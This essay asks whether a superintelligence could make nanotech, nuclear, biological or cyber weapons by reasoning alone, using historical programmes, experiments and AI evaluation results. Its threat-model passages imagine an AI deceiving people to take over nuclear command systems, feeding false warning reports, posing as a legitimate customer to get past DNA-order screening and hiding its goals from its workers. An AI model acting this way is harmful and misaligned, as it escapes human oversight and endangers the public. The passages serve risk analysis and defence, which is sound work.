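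A trillion probes working at Drexler's speed could finish the cube in a fifth of a second, but each probe would have to be made with atomic precision. Chipmakers' methods might produce large arrays of somewhat less precise ones. Alternatively, the probes could make more probes. If a device and each of its copies could copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, there would be about a trillion after 40 doublings, or about 11 hours. Every large claim for molecular nanotechnology relies on one of these two solutions, and no experiment has demonstrated either.

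### Gray goo

*Engines of Creation* introduced the term "gray goo" for self-copying machines that escape and consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler calculated that replicators doubling every 1,000 seconds would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if their supply of chemicals did not run out long before.

In 2004 Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", which had taken over public discussion of nanotechnology. A nanofactory is fixed in place and uses purified chemicals, so it could no more spread out of control than a car factory could. According to GiveWell, Drexler holds that gray goo could not arise by accident and somebody would have to design it. He and Phoenix consider it possible in principle but expect other dangers sooner, chiefly cheap weapons from ordinary nanofactories.

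A free-living replicator would also have to find its own energy and materials. Making a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, the heat the diamond would release if it burned. Sunlight at the ground averages very roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Machines that stored a tenth of that energy, much more than crops do, could add about 50 grams of diamond per square metre per day. So once the machines had covered the ground, a layer weighing one kilogram per square metre would take nearly three weeks to double, and the next doubling would take twice as long. Carbon would also limit growth, because the air above each square metre holds less than two kilograms of it.

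Scarce elements could impose a tighter limit. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, even though they need very little, and it would limit a replicator made mainly of metal far more. These limits would not protect people from machines designed to harm them, because such machines could do great damage even if their total mass stayed small.

### The "diamondoid bacteria" scenario

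Yudkowsky has proposed a scenario in which a superintelligence orders biological molecules from laboratories, uses them to make better machines, and eventually produces self-copying "diamondoid bacteria" that spread around the world and kill everyone. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

In 2023 a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations examined how close anyone had come to molecular nanotechnology. Most of the evidence comes from the Nanofactory Collaboration. It had planned to develop diamond mechanosynthesis, assemble complex structures and run the process in parallel by 2023, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. In one simulation, a tool that was meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface removed them again four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the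 same tool succeeded every time.

The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was too hard to image for the team to tell whether an attempt had worked. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all. AI might speed up the calculations, but somebody would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment had failed.

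This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people were trying. The Nanofactory Collaboration values the time and equipment its members donated at about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and $800,000 a year for the next three years. Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler's designs, told GiveWell that enlarging the field significantly would take about $150 million over ten years. Jones also guessed that a project that looked at silicon as well might have achieved something useful, and CBN has since done on silicon some of what the earlier group could not do on diamond.

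Many readers replied that a record of human failures has little bearing on a superintelligence, and that diamondoid bacteria were only an example. If that route is closed, they argued, a much better mind will find another. The physicist asked what could count as evidence against this claim if physical difficulty does not. Another reader compared the situation to a warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. If an engineer shows that the boilers are sound and is then told that the ship will hit a sandbar instead, the passengers should be somewhat less worried than before. The same reasoning seems right for diamondoid bacteria, since Yudkowsky presumably picked that example because it was convincing.

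### Thinking against experiments

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues more generally that no mind could skip the experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because every chip on it behaves in a known way. Nanomachines have no catalogue of well-tested parts. The laws of physics are known, but applying them exactly takes too much computation. An exact description of 100 interacting particles with two possible states each can require 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they check against experiments.

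Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. Others reply that a superintelligence could use a lot of computation to simulate a few basic parts and then treat them as building blocks, and that it could choose designs with wide safety margins, as engineers did when they built bridges without being able to calculate the stresses.

One commenter on another thread estimated that 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers would have perhaps a 40% chance of developing molecular nanotechnology if they had perfect memories and a billion years to think, but only 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations and effectively no useful experiments. The commenter thought a superintelligence might be more capable still. The person on the other side, who runs a company trying to build this kind of nanotechnology, gave the 10,000 no chance and compared their task to spending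 a billion years guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. On this view, they could not tell which of their approximations were sound, and some of the published results they relied on would be wrong.

The comparison with fingers is unfair because the behaviour of silicon follows from known physics, whereas the guessers know nothing from which they could work out the number of fingers. But the 40% is only an intuition, as the commenter more or less admitted. The CBN experiments offer evidence on both sides. When the tool pulls back after placing carbon, either its own bond to the carbon or the carbon's new bond to the silicon must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were within about 1% of each other in strength, with the tool's bond slightly stronger, but the tool's bond was the one that usually broke. Blue and colleagues reasoned from calculated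 bond strengths that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would make it better at removing silicon. The new tool, which also had shorter legs, removed silicon in all 163 trials. Calculation can already suggest good designs, but it can't yet settle close cases, and a long sequence of steps is likely to contain many of them.

If some experiments are unavoidable, the remaining disagreement is about how much AI could speed up the work. Another participant in these debates doubts that AI would speed up nanotechnology by more than about ten times. Many of the experiments must be done in sequence, because one needs the product of the last or because noise makes results hard to predict. Microscopes that can image atoms are slow and extremely sensitive to vibration. The first devices would probably break down often and need several rounds of redesign. One reader takes Yudkowsky to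 mean that a superintelligence could do about thirty years of human research in a few days, a speed-up of several thousand times.

Both figures imply how long the work that thinking can't shorten would take. If the research would take people thirty years, a tenfold limit means that about three years of it consists of experiments that have to happen in order. To finish in three days, a superintelligence would have to complete all of those experiments in that time. CBN's predecessor company was already at work in 2008, and it took until 2026 to publish a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Some of those years were spent waiting for the laboratory and some on ideas that a better mind would have had sooner or never pursued, but nobody has published an estimate of the proportions.

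## Nuclear weapons: design against materials

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, designed the atomic bomb in one place and produced the material for it in others. Its accounts survive, so the cost of each part can be compared. Nobody can yet say how the cost of a nanofactory would divide between ideas and everything else.

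A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined in usable form, so producing them takes industrial plants. The Manhattan Project's design laboratory was at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and its main plants were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

### Where the money and the people went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site through the end of 1945. The table gives these figures in dollars of the time and combines two small entries for other materials.

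| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20.6% |
| Other special materials | 130 | 6.9% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The Manhattan Project spent about 21 times as much at Oak Ridge and Hanford as at Los Alamos. Some of the Los Alamos money went to running experiments and building the bombs rather than to design. A perfect design on the first day would have saved at most 4% of the project's budget.

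But designing the plants also took ideas, and better ideas could have saved more money on the plants than on the bomb's design. Oak Ridge had three production plants that used different methods, partly because nobody knew at the start which would work best. The two largest cost about half a billion dollars each. Someone who knew in advance that one of those two would be enough might have saved a quarter of the project's budget, several times what the design laboratory cost.

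The workforce divided in much the same way. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to count 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944. Los Alamos and its related operations had a couple of thousand at most. Turnover was high, and construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workers every month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250.

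The Manhattan Project was officially created on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service, and the first test explosion came 35 months later, on 16 July 1945. The materials were still scarce then. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the United States never tested a bomb of the type it dropped on Hiroshima, because the plants could not have produced enough material for another before January 1946.

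### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and called the unknown next one the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons lab at Livermore in California, tested whether a few good physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one from published sources.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes government records, has released a heavily censored summary of the experiment. It began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion and that a small country could build in small numbers.

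They could read anything in the open literature and do calculations on the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. A committee of people who knew about weapons monitored them. The two groups communicated only in writing because the laboratory wanted to rule out hints from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but the physicists did not submit their design for a "hypothetical test" until April 1967, though they had spent only about three person-years on it. They learned whether the design was any good only after their last briefing, when James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the summary, told them that a real version would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice from the time also described the design as workable.

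The experiment comes unusually close to "intelligence alone" in the strict sense. Three people did well under those conditions, so a superintelligence presumably could too. This supports the view that reasoning can achieve a great deal, and is evidence against the idea that most countries lack the bomb because its designs are secret.

Unlike the people at Los Alamos, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of new publications on the relevant physics. When President Roosevelt first approved the wartime research in October 1941, nobody had yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction. The experiment is therefore evidence about repeating an invention, which is easier than making one. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs.

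The experiment left out nearly everything that had cost money in the 1940s. Nobody produced fissile material, made a part or set off an explosion. The plants of the physicists' imaginary country existed only in an appendix on costs, which listed production of the material as the major expense and assumed several hundred staff. The favourable verdict also came from people with secret test data and years of practice, whom a government relying only on published sources could not have consulted.

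Dobson and his colleagues thought their own design was credible without a test. But they wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons are much more powerful, and the United States had first tested them in 1952. The group had just shown how much they could do on paper, so their judgment is evidence that this next step needed a test, although a better mind might see a way to avoid one.

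### What the drawings leave out

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through practice, as well as a design on paper. If the last experienced designers died without training successors, they argue, the bomb would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted one later would have to go through something like the original invention again.

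They summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The wartime physicists had expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

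Other countries also took years to copy the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that was about to be tested. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took longer still, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

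MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories. By the 1990s the laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, which ran on the world's most powerful supercomputers. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had enough experience to exercise that judgement. The programs also depended on experiments. Dennis cites research finding that between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were done to check the programs' predictions rather than to try out a particular weapon.

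Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war. That could account for most of the four years even if its designers had understood Fuchs's papers perfectly. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American one. So spying gave the Soviets most of the design, but they still had to do nearly all of the other work.

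Livermore is a better example because a shortage of materials can't explain its early failures. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos and worked for a government that already had fissile material. Their first two tests failed. Dennis recounts that one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. The designers had chosen to try something quite different from the Los Alamos weapons, so the failures are stronger evidence that untested designs are risky than that copying is difficult. A superintelligence that invented a new kind of weapon would be in the same position as the Livermore designers, though with much better judgement.

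In the Nth Country Experiment, beginners produced a good design from books. This does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the experiment stopped at the stage where most of the practical skill is needed. Frank, who had no reason to play down the experiment, told audiences that even a stolen set of blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on understanding was much harder.

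The main reply is that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but does not prevent it. Dennis concludes that a programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop altogether. Every country that now has the bomb acquired the skill somehow. Equipment can also replace skill. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had built one, whereas a factory can now buy an accelerator. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves grant that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly if they had the material. *Constraining potential bomb builders*, a letter in Physics Today defending earlier research on the subject, predicts that a determined state will find whatever knowledge it needs, tacit or not.

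That reply seems right but incomplete. Tacit knowledge matters a good deal to a forecast of weeks, but much less to a forecast of decades. A superintelligence that could direct skilled people or capable robots would probably acquire this knowledge faster than any country has, but one that could only think would have no way to get the hands-on practice needed to learn it.

### Plants, inspectors and satellites

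Fissile material is a different kind of obstacle from weapon design, because knowledge alone cannot produce it. Someone has to build a plant, supply it and run it long enough to make the material. Even a plant designed by a superintelligence would give off heat and need deliveries.

For this reason, inspectors concentrate on materials. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that the last stages of making a weapon are hard to observe, whereas producing the material usually takes large facilities or releases detectable traces. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without them agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear sites. The agency uses visits, seals, cameras and operating records, and governments with spy satellites often share what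 they see.

The system has failed before. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that they had largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq, much of it at undeclared sites. The agency then gained wider inspection powers in countries that consent to them. Although Iraq had escaped notice, by MacKenzie and Spinardi's account it had still not solved the problems of producing the material when it lost the war. South Africa did build weapons in a small secret programme, but American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

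The 1940s plants are also a poor guide to what a plant must cost. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that manufacturing has advanced so far that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to produce fissile material. Kemp's group studied 21 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part that remains is knowing how to run a research and development programme.

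If Kemp is right, intelligence could help a great deal, because running a research programme depends largely on judgement. A superintelligence could notice early that a line of work was failing, choose between rival methods and organise thousands of tasks. It would still need people to follow its advice. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, finds that programmes have often stalled because of rivalry between departments, poor oversight or leaders who did not want the weapon badly enough. Better technical advice would not have solved all of these problems.

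Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because each advance tends to provoke a response. Montgomery's example is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole European plans for producing fissile material and later sold the technology to other countries. The plans were incomplete, and the buyers lacked the skill to use them well. The trade also gave intelligence agencies shipments to track, and by 2003 they could follow one bound for Libya from the factory that made the parts. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed the buyers down.

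Allison and Herzog are less confident. They point out that companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and that the same systems could supply expertise that weapons programmes once had to recruit. AI also helps inspectors search satellite images and trade records for anything unusual, but governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. Allison and Herzog model this by subtracting a detection score, which starts at 50 and rises in steps, from a concealment score, which starts at 20 and rises along a smooth curve. They admit that the numbers are illustrative, and the model can't predict when concealment might overtake detection. But it shows that the outcome depends on how fast each improves, and that a superintelligence working for the inspectors would matter as much as one working against them.

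A government owns land and can order its citizens to keep quiet. A superintelligence acting on its own would have to acquire a site through people or companies, arrange for supplies and staff, and avoid notice for as long as the work lasted. Greater intelligence could make a plant cheaper, more efficient and perhaps less conspicuous, but the superintelligence would still need one.

### Taking over a weapon that already exists

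These obstacles all concern making a new weapon. Nine governments already have nuclear weapons, and a system that gained control of one would not need the plants or the material to make its own. It also would not need to know how the weapon works, just as an officer with authority to launch a missile may understand very little about the physics of its warhead.

Taking control of an existing nuclear weapon requires access to its command system rather than the skill to build a bomb. Control depends on which people may give an order, how others check that the order is real, and which machines carry it. A superintelligence would have to deceive or persuade those people, or get into those machines. The difficulty of doing so has almost nothing to do with the cost of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, so evidence that bombs are hard to make gives little reassurance that existing ones are secure. Whether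 a nuclear war could end humanity is a separate question.

Governments mostly agree, at least in public, that people should keep this authority. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) opposes the weapons themselves, but its *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026) grants that no government or strategist is currently arguing for AI to make launch decisions. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, which had all boycotted the UN conference, to keep their weapons under human control, according to the Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

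AI is nevertheless entering the systems around nuclear weapons. The uses ICAN lists include identifying missile launches, analysing sensor data and modelling how a conflict might escalate. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that the safeguards for such uses do not yet exist and urges every nuclear-armed country to review its systems. None of these uses gives a program the authority to launch a weapon. But a president with minutes to respond to an attack can only act on what the warning system reports, so a program that controlled those reports could influence the decision whether to launch.

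## Biological weapons: knowledge, skill and laboratory work

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a poison that an organism makes, to harm people, animals or crops. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on producing fissile material, but a biological weapon needs no equivalent of the Oak Ridge plants because organisms copy themselves. For this reason, people who fear what AI could do most often name biology as the field where a catastrophic weapon is within reach.

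Hospitals, universities, vaccine makers and breweries also own much of the equipment that a biological weapons programme would use, so owning it doesn't indicate such a programme. Scientists publish a great deal about diseases because doctors need to treat them. Natural epidemics prove that deadly pathogens can exist and spread, whereas nobody has comparable proof that Drexler's nanofactories are possible. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

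The infectious disease doctor Amesh Adalja has given many lectures along these lines, and writes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that someone in the audience almost always asks why no large-scale attack has happened if it is so easy. Adalja admits that he usually has no satisfactory answer.

### Why past programmes struggled

One possible reason is that few people want to start an epidemic that could spread to their own side. Another is that the work is harder than it sounds. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success.

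Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later turned the article into a book based on archives and interviews with former weapons scientists from both countries. She attributes the difficulty partly to working with living organisms, which behave less predictably than machined bomb parts because they respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Tacit knowledge therefore matters even more here than in nuclear work. She concludes that development is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expected, however much they spend.

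The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The programme had money, trained scientists and state protection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, nevertheless titles the chapter about it "failed integration". Research and production took place at separate sites, and secrecy kept their staff from talking freely. The developers knew things that their written instructions did not convey to the production staff.

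Small secret groups have a different problem, because they can recruit only people they trust and can't ask outsiders for help when their work goes wrong. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, was rich and had members with science degrees. It tried for several years in the early 1990s to use biological weapons, without any known deaths. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book discusses how secrecy constrains small programmes like this one.

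*Book review*, an essay on the book, concludes that weapons programmes tend to fail because they neither keep nor share their tacit knowledge. Their staff then have to solve problems that others in their field have already solved, and promising ideas develop extremely slowly or fail.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to a superintelligence. Bad management caused many of the failures, and a superintelligence should be an excellent manager. It could remember every result, notice when two teams were repeating each other's work, and abandon a bad plan without worrying about anyone's career. But it would know only what its workers told it or its instruments recorded. If it had to keep its purpose secret from the workers, they would be less likely to report the details that mattered.

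The historical evidence is also dated, because the United States ended its programme in 1969 and the Soviet one officially ended in 1992, before laboratories could read and write DNA cheaply. The Soviet Union did produce weapons despite its difficulties, so its record shows that effort on this scale can be very wasteful, but not that the work is too difficult for anyone to do.

### Written tests

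If missing skill was one of the main obstacles, it matters whether AI can supply it. In 2025, researchers from SecureBio (a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics), the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university tried to measure this with the Virology Capabilities Test. Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that they asked virologists for very hard practical questions whose answers are difficult to find on the internet. A typical question describes an experiment and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause.

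Virologists with doctorates scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The experts' low score shows how hard the questions were. In a laboratory, these virologists could look at the experiment, ask a colleague and try again.

Scores have risen since then. *Section 2*, a summary of the safety evaluations Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 57.4% for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In November, the AI company Reflection reported that its model Beam was among the best on the questions without images. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also covers a related test from SecureBio on laboratory work with organisms that infect people. A score of 31% on that test beats the median expert's, and all 13 models Reflection evaluated scored between 48.3% and 61%. Only one percentage point separated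 the best five, so the test is no longer much use for ranking them.

AI also helps beginners with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test, which required long answers, the two groups scored about the same.

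### A trial in a real laboratory

None of this shows that a beginner with AI could do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the non-profit Active Site that tested this. The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, and all with very little laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or tested only short tasks.

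The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They were taught only safety and, beforehand, how to use AI. Their five tasks together represented the stages of making a virus, but they did not have to combine the stages into a single process.

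On the trial's main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

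The other results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a model they chose afterwards to combine the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models probably helped these beginners a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

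Most experts had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
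| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, even for the people without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so this could be chance, but we would also expect it if much of their skill is tacit, because people who have had a skill for years easily forget that they had to learn it.

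After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, they put the chance at 0.7%.

More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells in at most 156 hours, which counts against the importance of tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still considers a lack of practical skill a significant barrier for people without training. It also cites an analysis that concludes that the barrier is overstated and that the laboratory results underestimate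 the risk.

### Why the results differ

An expert who writes a test question has already solved much of the problem by using the right technical terms, including the observations that matter and leaving out most of those that don't. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are difficult to explain in words.

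The beginners may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The trial measured what an untrained person could do with a model, which might be much less than a trained person could do with it.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The writer, speaking personally, would like such trials about every six months, as well as trials of whether AI helps teams of experts develop something new. Those would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

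Neither kind of evidence is very informative about a system far more capable than today's. If a superintelligence answered every question correctly, that would show it could diagnose problems that somebody had already described well. The trial is evidence about what a person can do with a 2025 chatbot, but a superintelligence might be a far better teacher. If it had money, it could also look for experienced people instead of teaching beginners, and its skill at finding and persuading them might matter more than its knowledge of biology.

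Everyone in the trial had free use of a laboratory with the materials already there, and better advice can't supply either. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project on their own.

### What the companies and biologists conclude

Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes between helping people make existing biological or chemical weapons and helping them develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with existing weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

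In August the company rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones, according to a summary by the trading platform Webull. A capable model can still be rated low-risk, because the rating also accounts for safeguards and how many people would try to misuse the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic has fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. It now sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical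 research can apply for Mythos.

Scientists disagree about whether measures like these are enough. MIT Technology Review's *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* reported in September 2026 that quite a few think they are. The history of state programmes and the Active Site trial give this view some support, at least for attackers without training.

Steph Guerra (2026) takes the opposite view in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra wants several layers of defence in place before anyone shows that AI can produce an effective weapon. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, because the less careful ones can choose to do nothing. Inglesby wants the law to require evaluation of each new model before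 release.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Safeguards on a company's model may work well against a customer who asks it for help. They offer much less protection against a superintelligence pursuing its own goal, because it would not need to ask another model for help. The only remaining obstacles would be outside the model.

### What a superintelligence would still need

To make a biological weapon, a superintelligence would need supplies, a way to do the physical work and a way to test the results. Nature and medicine have already provided much of the evidence about existing diseases, and the main difficulty in reproducing one is practical skill. Inventing something new would require more testing, because some questions about it can't be answered from existing records.

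Reasoning without experiments works poorly in biology. In a report on its own laboratory tests, OpenAI contrasts biology with mathematics, where people can check an idea rigorously without experiments. Most advances in biology depend on running experiments, learning from the results and trying again. AlphaFold made many experiments on protein shapes unnecessary, but predicting a protein's shape is a much narrower problem than predicting how an organism behaves in a human body. Insilico's first molecules bound their target as intended but had faults that only laboratory tests revealed.

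A superintelligence would need fewer attempts than a human team, though nobody knows how many fewer. It could also run many experiments at once if it had enough laboratories. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow, and laboratory results only partly predict what happens in people. The only full test of how a new disease spreads through a population is an outbreak, which would alert doctors and governments.

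Remote laboratories run experiments for researchers who have no laboratory of their own. Customers send instructions over the internet, and robots or staff do the work and send back the results. A superintelligence could use such a laboratory to run experiments without a body, but it would depend on an organisation that keeps records and decides which customers and kinds of work to accept. The machines also do best at routine tasks, while unusual ones still need a person who can tell when something looks wrong.

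Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can also refuse orders, and many check what was ordered and who the customer is. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers it a major gap that American rules do not bind every private supplier. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls the present checks uneven and recommends that the government develop a standard system that uses AI to examine orders. Screening would be useful against both people and programs, because it does not require knowing which of them placed the order.

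A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human criminal at posing as a legitimate customer. The defenders would have AI too, and they could add checks that a good cover story would not satisfy, such as visits to the laboratory receiving the order. A government that ran its own laboratories could avoid most commercial checks. A superintelligence with a government's help could avoid them too, and it would also have the staff and buildings it needed.

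## Mathematics, code-breaking and cyber weapons

Solving a mathematical problem usually requires no experiments or measurements of the outside world, and a computer can often check a proposed answer in seconds. Code-breaking and the search for flaws in software share most of these advantages. Cyber weapons, programs that break into or damage other people's computers, are the only weapons made entirely of information. If intelligence alone can produce a powerful weapon, it will most likely be a cyber weapon.

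### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. They date from the nineteenth century, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that work on a task with little supervision, had found a blowup.

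Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours and that their example uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work combined. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

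A computer checked every step of the proof using Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in strict logical form. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that takes much less time than checking the whole argument by hand.

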